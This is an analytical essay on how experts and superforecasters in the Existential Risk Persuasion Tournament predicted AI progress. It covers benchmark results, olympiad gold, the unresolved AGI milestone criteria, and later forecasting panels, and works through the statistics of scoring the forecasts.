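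AI nearly reached a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) a year earlier, in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of gold. A gold that year would have been easier to dispute, because people first translated the problems into a formal language and the systems took up to three days on some of them. No AI system had reached a gold-level score when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* came out shortly before the 2025 contest.

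At the 2025 contest, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits, which removed the main objections to the 2024 result.

IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same standards they used for the students. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs, so a sceptic could question how independent or strict the grading was. But a question about the first AI gold needs only one success, so Google DeepMind's result is enough even if OpenAI's is discounted.

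A more literal objection is that neither system won a medal, because the IMO gives medals only to students. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the question as being about the year when AI will "win a gold medal", and the result as "gold-level performance". Treating the two as equivalent is sensible, because requiring an actual medal would have made the question about whether the IMO would change its rules, which few forecasters can have had in mind.

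Small differences in wording did matter on other sites. The Manifold question *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" two weeks after the contest because the public couldn't use either of the winning models. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in September 2025, with an estimate of August 2026. Forecasting all three questions correctly would have required predicting both what AI could do and how companies would release it.

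### Turning percentiles into probabilities

Participants gave percentiles, so the institute had to work out the probability of each result from them. Its summary doesn't explain how, and the choice of method can change the probabilities substantially.

The simplest method is to draw straight lines between the percentiles. Take a forecaster whose 75th percentile for MATH is 88% and whose 95th is 95%. A score of 90% is two-sevenths of the way from one to the other, so it falls at about the 81st percentile:

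75 + (2/7) × 20 ≈ 80.7

This forecaster gave about a 19% chance of a score of 90% or more.

A group's probability also depends on how one combines its members' forecasts. The institute could have estimated the probability from the group's median percentiles, or calculated each member's probability and averaged the results. If five experts put the probability of an outcome at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 59%, the median would be 5% and the average 21.4%.

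The MATH figures appear to conflict. The experts' group forecast had a 95th percentile of 95%, which implies a probability only slightly above 5% of a score of at least 94.8%, but the institute reported 21.4%. The institute may have averaged individual probabilities, as in the example, so that a few optimistic experts raised the figure.

The XPT question may also have resolved on a lower score than Barnett's. Steinhardt says the tournament asked about 2024, while the Forecasting Research Institute wrote on X that participants had forecast scores for June 2025. The date matters because the first models trained to reason at length came out in September 2024 and did much better on MATH.

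The results also depend on which scores the rules count as valid. In 2023, a method for choosing the best of many attempted solutions improved GPT-4's accuracy on MATH by about 10 percentage points, but Steinhardt excluded the result because the method used training data that the rules prohibited. Readers of his post also disagreed about a score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One objected that a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which does not test mathematical reasoning.

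The superforecasters' 2.3% on the olympiad question is especially uncertain because the lowest percentile participants gave was the 5th. Whether 2.3% is an average or a median, at least half of the superforecasters must have given gold by July 2025 less than a 5% chance, so the result came before the earliest date they had stated. A forecast whose 5th percentile is 2027 is compatible with a probability of either 4% or 0.1% for 2025, so the institute had to assume something about the shape of the forecasts below the 5th percentile.

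### How strongly the results favour the experts

Bayes' rule gives a natural way to compare two forecasters. If one of them gave a result three times the probability that the other did, the result should triple the odds that the first has the better picture of the world. For several independent results, the ratios multiply. Applied to the four AI questions, this gives

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

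or odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who had started out with no preference between the groups would now be more than 98% confident that the experts understood AI progress better.

The odds depend heavily on the olympiad figure, which is uncertain. They fall to about 37 to 1 if the superforecasters' real probability was 4% rather than 2.3%, and rise to about 149 to 1 if it was 1%. Without the olympiad, they are about 17 to 1.

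The larger problem is that the results aren't independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and one better model can set records on all of them. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a tuned version of it set the MATH record. The models that reached gold level at the IMO in 2025 were also language models, and they used the kind of long reasoning that had already raised scores on MATH. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 was therefore likely to be wrong on all four questions.

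If the results were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. Most people in both groups would have rejected those odds, because they would have thought that if AI won gold at the IMO by 2025, it would almost certainly do well on school-level mathematics too.

At the other extreme, suppose AI is certain to reach the three benchmark scores if it wins gold by 2025. The joint probability is then the probability of the olympiad result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The odds in the experts' favour drop from 65:1 to less than 4:1.

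A simple model shows why extra benchmarks may add so little evidence. Suppose language models could improve either quickly or slowly, and only quick improvement could produce these results. The experts and superforecasters agree on what results quick improvement would produce, but the experts give it a 25% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%. The results then favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, whether there are four benchmarks or forty. Someone who started with no preference between the groups would end up about 71% confident in the experts.

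The reality is probably somewhere between these cases, since reading a long story and proving a theorem are different skills. But even 65 to 1 would not quite mean that the experts' forecasts were more accurate. The institute's benchmark figures seem to be the probabilities of a score at or above the actual one, which favors optimistic forecasts. A forecaster certain that AI would score 100% on MATH would have given 100% probability to "94.8% or more" and still have been wrong. A fairer comparison would use the probability each group gave to scores close to the real one.

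Dependence between the questions also affects how badly the groups appear to have done. For a well-calibrated forecaster, figures like those in the first table should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the four questions are independent, the chance that the figures add up to *s* or less is *s*⁴/24, for *s* up to 1. The superforecasters' figures add up to 0.389 and the experts' to 0.985. A calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly as the superforecasters about once in 1,000 times, and at least as badly as the experts about once in 25. If a single surprise had moved all four results together, the chances would be closer to one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

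## Where the unresolved milestone questions stand

The XPT's two broadest milestone questions appear to still be open as of December 2026. Unlike the benchmark and olympiad questions, they don't depend on tests that people were going to run anyway.

The advanced AI question requires one system to meet four criteria. Current AI systems almost certainly meet two of them, broad question answering and interview-level programming. The other two are passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, for which the evidence comes from shorter conversations, and learning *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, for which it comes from different games.

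### Passing as human for two hours

Most of the recent Turing tests have been short. In the largest, described in *Who are you?* (2026), over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. They guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of the games against a machine.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. At the end of the games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the researchers' preregistered standard for passing.

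Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's study has the format closest to the XPT's, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses its transcripts. Their 284 participants each completed eight five-minute rounds. An interrogator talked to a person and a machine side by side, then had to pick the person. Participants who said they knew a lot about language models were not consistently better at this. This suggests that expert judges would do no better, but the evidence is weak because knowing about language models isn't the same as having practice at exposing them.

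Two hours is 24 times as long as one of these rounds, and small clues add up. Suppose each five-minute stretch gives a judge an independent clue of the same strength, and that the judge is right with probability *p* after one stretch. After *n* stretches, the judge's accuracy is

Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(*p*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge who is right 55% of the time after five minutes would be right 73% of the time after two hours, and 60% would become 89%. Real conversations could go either way. The judge may run out of ideas, or may catch the machine contradicting something it wrote an hour earlier.

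The Finnish experiment can't rule out a small advantage of this kind. With only 33 definite verdicts, a 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 34% to 69%.

No published experiment seems to have used the two-hour adversarial format. Traders commenting on the prediction market *AGI When?* didn't know of any rigorous test planned before 2029, when they expected the wagering site Long Bets to organise one. That test would settle a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and its rules call for two-hour interviews. One trader thought it more likely that Kurzweil or Kapor would concede without a test.

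### Questions and programming

The question-answering criterion is the easiest to judge. MMLU is no longer difficult for advanced systems, according to Texas A&M University (2026), and nearly 1,000 researchers have written a much harder 2,500-question exam, Humanity's Last Exam. But the XPT's criterion requires only high competency across diverse fields, so a system could meet it without doing well on the new exam.

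APPS scores are harder to find because developers have largely moved on to more difficult programming tests. One is MirrorCode, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 466*. Models have to reimplement whole existing programs, and they produced at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run scoring over 99% on four more. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a program for analysing evolutionary trees, in several programming languages for between $100 and $400. At 16,000 lines, gotree is far larger than an interview-level exercise.

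Someone with access to the model would still have to run it on APPS and publish the score, but this would be a small job.

### The Atari game

Specialised programs mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago. In 2018, Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* described a family of algorithms that solved all three of the game's distinct levels and scored over 400,000 points on average, compared with a previous best average of 11,347. But Go-Explore needed far more than 100 hours of play and can't hold a conversation.

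General-purpose models have recently finished games that are longer and more complicated:

- Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, in about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).
- GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, in September 2026. It succeeded on its third attempt, using software it had written itself to play the game, as the blogger Kenny reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026).
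- GPT-6 Astra also finished the puzzle game *Portal*, for less than $600 at the standard price, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

Similar success at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not count, because in the *Portal* run the game was paused while the model was thinking. The XPT's limit is 100 hours of "real-time play", which could mean only the time when the game is moving or could include the pauses. If pauses count, a model that thinks for a minute before each second of play would use 61 hours of the limit for every hour the game is moving.

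The criterion also requires the system to *learn* the game. Language models have probably read walkthroughs of a game from 1984, and in the *NetHack* run the model could consult the game's source code. A strict judge might object that a model with a walkthrough is following instructions rather than learning the game. A lenient judge could accept such a model, because the criterion limits the amount of play and doesn't mention reading.

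Unfamiliar games avoid this problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that the model has not seen before. That score is better evidence of the ability the Atari criterion was meant to capture than a win at *Montezuma's Revenge* would be, but it doesn't count towards resolving the question.

### Four tests for one system

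The results above come from several different models. A research team may need months to run and publish a Turing test, by which time developers have released a newer model to which the result doesn't apply. Researchers could therefore have demonstrated each ability in some system without any single system having passed all four tests.

The "weak AGI" question on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has a similar Atari criterion. The system must explore all 24 rooms of the game, working from the screen image and the standard controls. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick pointed out in February 2026 that the game was the only criterion left to meet.

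In June 2026, the Metaculus community's median date for this question was June 2028. The median had also been in 2028 when the XPT closed, before nearly four years of rapid progress.

In between, the median had been as early as February 2027, with a 25% chance of resolution by November 2025 and a 75% chance by December 2029. The median could have moved later just because time passed without a resolution. Linear interpolation between those percentiles puts about 37% of the probability on dates before mid-June 2026. Removing those dates and leaving everything else unchanged moves the median to about March 2029. The actual median was nine months earlier than that, so forecasters had apparently become somewhat more optimistic about progress in the time remaining.

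Some XPT participants foresaw the problem with the game in their teams' write-ups. To see how much it could matter, suppose a system has all four abilities by the start of 2027, and each year there is a 20% chance that someone runs the missing tests. The chance that nobody has run them by the end of 2034 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In that case, the question would resolve within the superforecasters' 90% range, even though the technology had arrived eight years before the range began.

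The delay could also be much shorter. Hobbyists ran some of the recent game attempts, and one of them could try *Montezuma's Revenge* for a few hundred dollars. The Turing test isn't very expensive either, since fifty two-hour sessions, each with one judge and one human contestant, would take 200 person-hours. The main obstacle is that no one has a reason to run these particular tests on the same model.

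### What an early date would mean

If the question resolves before 2035, the date will be outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and if it resolves before 2029, the date will also be outside the AI specialists' range.

A resolution date between 2029 and 2035 would favour the specialists. They gave a 5% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2046. A straight line between those points gives about 21% by 2035, roughly four times the superforecasters' 5%. If the question is still open in 2035, that would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.2 to 1 (95% against 79%). This would be weak evidence even if researchers were testing every new model, and the lack of testing makes it weaker.

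If the question resolves before 2029, both groups will have been badly surprised. It would be hard to tell which group was closer, because neither gave a percentile below the 5th. Some individuals would look better than their group, since about half of the superforecasters had a 5th percentile of 2035 or earlier.

### What Nick Bostrom has said

Bostrom does not appear to have affirmed that AGI exists, although his recent comments suggest he thinks it is getting closer. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told *The London Standard* in September 2025 that the world was "on the track towards" AGI. He also said he was impressed by the speed of recent progress.

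In early 2026 Bostrom published a working paper on the best time to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration. The paper treats superintelligence as still to come, but this doesn't settle his view on AGI, which is a lower bar. On Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2026, he said AI was moving so fast that following it was almost a full-time job. Shortform's summary of the episode, *#2525* (2026), describes the arrival date of AGI as uncertain.

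NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) summarizes his September 2026 remarks as a claim that AI agents have attained human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". Andhrajyothy's Telugu report, *ఏఐ ఇప్పటికే మనుషుల్లా ఆలోచిస్తోంది* (2026), gives a more cautious version, in which he said that some current agents display self-awareness, an understanding of their situation and moral reasoning.

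These claims are about minds, not general ability. Consciousness doesn't require the ability to do a person's job, as animals show, and an AI system might do that job without being conscious. So the remarks shouldn't resolve the question, but they show how hard it could be to resolve. If Bostrom said that AGI existed "for all practical purposes", the Forecasting Research Institute would have to decide, perhaps from a journalist's paraphrase, whether that counted as an affirmation. It could avoid some of this trouble by asking him directly.

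Forecasters also had to allow for Bostrom's standards, which may differ from their own. Let *g* be the probability that AGI exists by 2030 according to the forecaster's own standard, *a* the probability that Bostrom affirms it if it does, and *f* the probability that he affirms it anyway if it doesn't. The forecast should then be

*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

With *g* at 10%, *a* at 80% and *f* at 1%, the answer is about 9%, the same as the AI specialists' median. A superforecaster who answered 1% can't have put *f* much above 1%, even if they were certain that AGI would not exist, so they had to be almost sure that Bostrom wouldn't use a looser standard than their own. That confidence looks excessive, because he now seems willing to credit AI agents with something like consciousness, which many researchers dispute.

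Relying on Bostrom does have one advantage over the four tests, because he can consider any evidence. If a system were doing most office work in 2030, he could call it AGI even if no one had tested it on an Atari game. Both groups expected a system to pass the four tests years before Bostrom affirmed that AGI existed, but the reverse could easily happen.

### Economic questions due in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute also lists three economic questions related to AI that will resolve in 2030. They cover American spending on computer research and development (R&D), labour force participation in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These questions are about how companies and workers respond to AI, whereas benchmarks measure what a model can do under test conditions.

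A large rise in companies' R&D spending on new computing technology would suggest that they expect further progress to be profitable, which can't be inferred from a high test score. But the figure could miss much of the AI boom, because building a data centre generally counts as capital investment rather than research. It would also be ambiguous if AI started doing the research, since companies might spend less because each project is cheaper, or more because each dollar achieves more.

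Labour force participation is the most direct check on whether AI is replacing people, but it reacts slowly because it counts people who are looking for work as well as those who have it. In a country with 100 adults, of whom 60 have jobs and 4 are looking for one, participation is 64%. If AI eliminates 10 jobs and everyone who loses one looks for another, participation is still 64%, although unemployment has more than tripled. It falls to 59% only if half of them stop looking. An ageing population can also lower participation, even if AI has no effect, so forecasters would need to compare the result with the earlier trend.

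The software share of GDP could fall even while AI transforms the industry. Suppose software and information services make up 10% of the economy. If AI doubles their output but cuts prices by 60%, their revenue falls by a fifth, and their share drops to about 8% if nothing else changes. Much of the benefit would appear elsewhere, such as in the profits of a bank that needs fewer programmers. A rising share would therefore be good evidence that AI companies are capturing a lot of value, but a flat or falling share could mean either that AI had achieved little or that it had become cheap.

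## Overall accuracy and whose timelines it supports

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, but they were no more accurate overall. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

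At least four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the mathematics olympiad. The tournament's other 134 questions were still open, including the ones about 2030 and beyond.

### How accurate the groups were

The questions came in different units, such as dollars, tonnes and test scores, so comparing forecasters across all of them requires a common scale. The institute reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations. The usual formula for a standardised score is

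*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is one forecaster's accuracy, *μ* is the average accuracy and *σ* is the standard deviation of accuracy across forecasters. Suppose forecasters miss the price of hydrogen by $3.50 on average, with a standard deviation of $1. Someone who misses by only $2.50 is then one standard deviation better than average.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gap of that size is like the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

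Both groups forecast far more accurately than the educated members of the public whom the institute surveyed. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Some of this gap may be due to effort, because the participants had months to research their answers and could win money.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

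On questions about unlikely events, even a forecaster who gives the correct probabilities will often score worse than the no-change rule. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 3% every time gets a small penalty for each event that doesn't occur, while the no-change rule, which always answers 0%, gets none. The chance that none of the 20 occurs is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so the rule will probably score better. If at least one occurs, the forecaster scores slightly better.

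The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI. For MATH, it would have predicted the 2022 record of 50.3%, about 30 points below the experts' median, which was itself too low.

The trend rule matters more for timelines. The superforecasters' answers produced late dates in the compute models mainly because they expected growth in training spending to slow sharply. The accuracy study gives some reason to distrust forecasts that depart from a trend within two or three years. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050, by which time spending could not have kept growing at its recent rate.

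### What taking the median can and can't fix

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If participants' accuracy followed a bell curve, the median forecast would be more accurate than about 84% of individual participants. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Combining forecasts works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. It can't remove a mistake that they all share. For the average of *n* forecasters, the expected squared error is

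*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

where *b* is the shared error and *σ* is the standard deviation of their individual errors, which are assumed to be independent. Medians behave in a similar way.

If forecasters share no error, the average of nine forecasts has one-ninth the expected squared error of a single forecast. But if the shared error *b* is as large as *σ*, the standard deviation of their individual errors, averaging nine forecasts only reduces the expected squared error from 2*σ*² to 1.11*σ*², and averaging 33 reduces it to 1.03*σ*².

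These numbers match those for the advanced AI question, which about 33 superforecasters and nine AI specialists answered. Both groups underestimated AI on every resolved question about its capabilities, so it is plausible that they share a large error. If they do, having more forecasters gives the superforecasters' median date little advantage in accuracy.

### Opposite errors on AI and climate

Participants expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on the two climate questions below.

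| Outcome in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

An invented example shows how such errors can cancel. Experts give a 60% chance that an AI system will reach some test score by 2024 and a 60% chance that hydrogen will fall below some price. Superforecasters give each a 40% chance. The AI system reaches the score, but hydrogen stays above that price. The table gives the Brier penalties, where lower is better.

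| | AI question | Hydrogen question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.52 |

The totals are identical, although the superforecasters' penalty on the AI question is more than twice the experts'. With three such AI questions and one about hydrogen, the experts would win 0.84 to 1.24. Whether the groups tie therefore depends partly on how many questions the organisers asked about each subject.

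The AI questions had little weight in the study's measure of overall accuracy. Suppose the institute had standardised the scores on each question and then averaged them. If the AI specialists had been one standard deviation better on four AI questions and no better on the other 34, their average would have been only about 0.11 higher.

The "experts" in the overall comparison also vary by subject. AI specialists count as experts on the MATH score, and climate specialists count as experts on the price of hydrogen. A climate specialist's mistake about hydrogen lowers the experts' overall score but is not direct evidence about an AI specialist's judgment of AI.

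It may be indirect evidence, though. People often choose to study a technology because they expect it to matter, so specialists in general may expect too much of their own field. The AI specialists could then have done well on these four questions only because AI moved quickly, as would anyone who always predicted rapid progress.

Questions on which AI progress fell short of expectations would help to show whether the specialists' forecasts reflected knowledge or just enthusiasm about AI. An older analysis from Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus prize tournament on AI progress had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress in computing power, in measures based on research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. All four of the XPT's AI results were about performance on tests, so they can't show whether the specialists would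 have been too optimistic about anything else.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

So far, the most accurate short-run forecasters do not share a view of the long run, though the tournament's designers had hoped they might. The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

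Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for timelines. The risk results are a poor substitute, because someone can expect AGI soon and still think extinction is very unlikely.

The tournament's data are public, so someone could run the analysis, but it might not reveal much. About 57 people forecast the date of advanced AI. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be at least about 0.26 to be statistically significant.

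Luck in the accuracy scores would also weaken any correlation. If only a fraction *r* of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √*r*

If skill accounted for 30% of the variation in accuracy, and the true correlation between skill and timelines were 0.4, the expected correlation between accuracy and timelines would be about 0.22, which is too weak to be statistically significant with 57 people. A result near zero therefore wouldn't prove that good forecasters have no distinctive view of when AGI will arrive.

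As a group, the AI specialists were more accurate on AI and also expected advanced AI sooner. But this compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways. In 2030, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

### Whether reciprocal scores favour late dates

Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than the experts and, as Hadshar puts it, "tended to be more skeptical of high risks and fast progress". One argument for their later dates is that people who predict careful judgments well are probably good forecasters, so their scepticism deserves extra weight.

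The argument holds only if reciprocal scores track accuracy over decades. Hadshar cites evidence that these scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but says there isn't enough evidence of a link for long-range questions. The superforecasters' advantage came only from predicting one another's forecasts, which may reflect familiarity rather than skill.

In the accuracy study, the superforecasters tied with the experts overall on the questions that resolved and did worse on AI, despite their higher reciprocal scores. This is only a partial test, but it suggests that those higher scores didn't reflect better forecasting in general. Reciprocal scores might still help identify the better forecasters within each group.

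In both groups, the people in the top fifth for reciprocal scores gave a lower median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 than their group as a whole. The five AI specialists in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the specialists. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This pattern is harder to dismiss because superforecasters' familiarity with one another doesn't obviously explain why the specialists show it too.

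Part of it could arise because people assume that others think as they do. Suppose a person who believes *x* predicts a group's median *m* as *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* measures how much their own belief distorts the prediction. With two groups to predict, the total squared error is

*w*²[(*x* − *m*₁)² + (*x* − *m*₂)²]

This is smallest when *x* is halfway between the two medians. The best reciprocal scores would then go to people whose own views lie between the groups, whether or not those views are correct. For the date of advanced AI, halfway between 2046 and 2060 is 2053, so a high score would be a sign that a forecaster gave a moderate date rather than a late one.

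This can't be the whole explanation, because the top scorers' forecasts of extinction were below both groups' medians instead of between them. The top scorers may have been more careful forecasters who had good reasons to think the risk was low. But their extinction forecasts don't show whether they expected AGI later than others did.

### The case for the AI specialists

The AI specialists have a better record on AI than the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how well different kinds of forecaster do on near-term questions, and treats the results as an important guide to how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts. By that standard, the specialists' forecast of 2046 deserves more weight than the superforecasters' 2060. The specialists underestimated AI progress too, which is some reason to expect a date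 before 2046.

Accurate forecasts of test scores are weak evidence that someone's forecasts of the milestones will be accurate, because a person can have a good sense of how quickly language models improve on exams without knowing how long it will take to make them reliable at work that is hard to check. The four results are also closely related, so they may reflect little more than one good judgment about language models.

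The few specialists who answered the milestone questions may also not be the people who made the best benchmark forecasts.

### The case for the superforecasters

Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on a large number of questions across many subjects, whereas the specialists' advantage in the XPT is based on four questions. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink than domain experts. Superforecasters had not chosen AI as a career, so they had less reason to believe in advance that it would soon transform the world. Their caution about new technology also made their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture more accurate than the experts'.

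The economy also gives them some support. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that AI capabilities have advanced faster than nearly everyone predicted, but that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now. If AGI means AI that can cheaply replace human labour, AI may achieve high benchmark scores long before AGI arrives.

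This case assumes either that general forecasting skill carries over to AI or that AI will spread as slowly as most technologies have. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others. It adds that even subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, so this alone is no reason to prefer the specialists. In the XPT, though, the specialists' optimistic forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' cautious ones on every AI question that has resolved.

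The lack of a large economic effect so far doesn't favour the superforecasters much either. The specialists expected faster growth eventually, but their median chance of transformative growth by 2070 was only 15%, so an ordinary economy in 2026 is consistent with both groups' forecasts.

### Correcting both groups

Which group's forecasts to use may matter less than how much to correct both. Counting from 2022, the superforecasters expected AI to take 13 years to win gold at the mathematics olympiad and the experts expected 8, but it took 3. For advanced AI, the superforecasters expected 38 years and the specialists expected 24. In both cases, the superforecasters' estimate was about 1.6 times the other group's.

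If each group's wait for advanced AI is too long by the same factor as its wait for olympiad gold, the corrected waits are

38 × 3/13 ≈ 9 years for the superforecasters

24 × 3/8 = 9 years for the specialists

Both give a date of about 2031. One question is far too little evidence to justify a correction this large, and mathematics has been unusually favourable to AI because computers can check many of the answers. Applying the same reasoning to hydrogen or carbon capture would move both groups' dates later.

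## Whether other forecasting exercises missed in the same way

Forecasters had already underestimated AI in a contest that closed before the XPT began. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a competition on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the record score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

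| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the contestants' forecasts. The size of the MATH error was partly due to timing, because Google announced Minerva on the day the question resolved. If Google had waited another day, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high. But the contestants had also predicted a score of a little over 50% for 2025, and AI would still have reached roughly that level three years early if the announcement had come a day later.

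Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which might explain some of the misses. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, commented under Steinhardt's post that the limit probably made little difference on MATH. He was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance the limit had made his range too narrow to include the result.

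Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record for 2026. The group used software without this limit and gave about a 75% chance that the 2026 record would be lower than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

### A panel of invited experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began monthly surveys in June 2025 and published its first results that November. According to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

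The XPT advertised for applicants, while LEAP started from lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists among LEAP's experts. LEAP therefore had far more AI specialists than the five or nine who answered the XPT's milestone questions.

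The experts still chose whether to take part, and only about 7% of the people on the expanded lists did. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how interesting each person found AI.

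LEAP also requires less work from its participants than the XPT did. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy and good rationales. Each survey has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes, or about eight minutes per question. Superforecasters spent about twice as long. Panel members explain their forecasts in writing, but LEAP has no equivalent of the XPT's four months of team debate.

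In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as in the XPT, but the gap was small. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%.

The wider range of experts doesn't seem to explain why the gap was so small, because the AI specialists on the panel were not much more optimistic than the other experts. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another, 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

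In a widely quoted LEAP result, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" progress was the scenario closest to reality. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error. The two differ because someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario would answer 23%, even if they thought there was no chance of a majority choosing it.

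### LEAP forecasts that AI has already passed

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but some forecasts have already turned out to be too low. The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score in mid-2025 was 19%. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Todd reports that AI scored 94% by September 2026, so it passed the experts' forecast more than four years early.

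The panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

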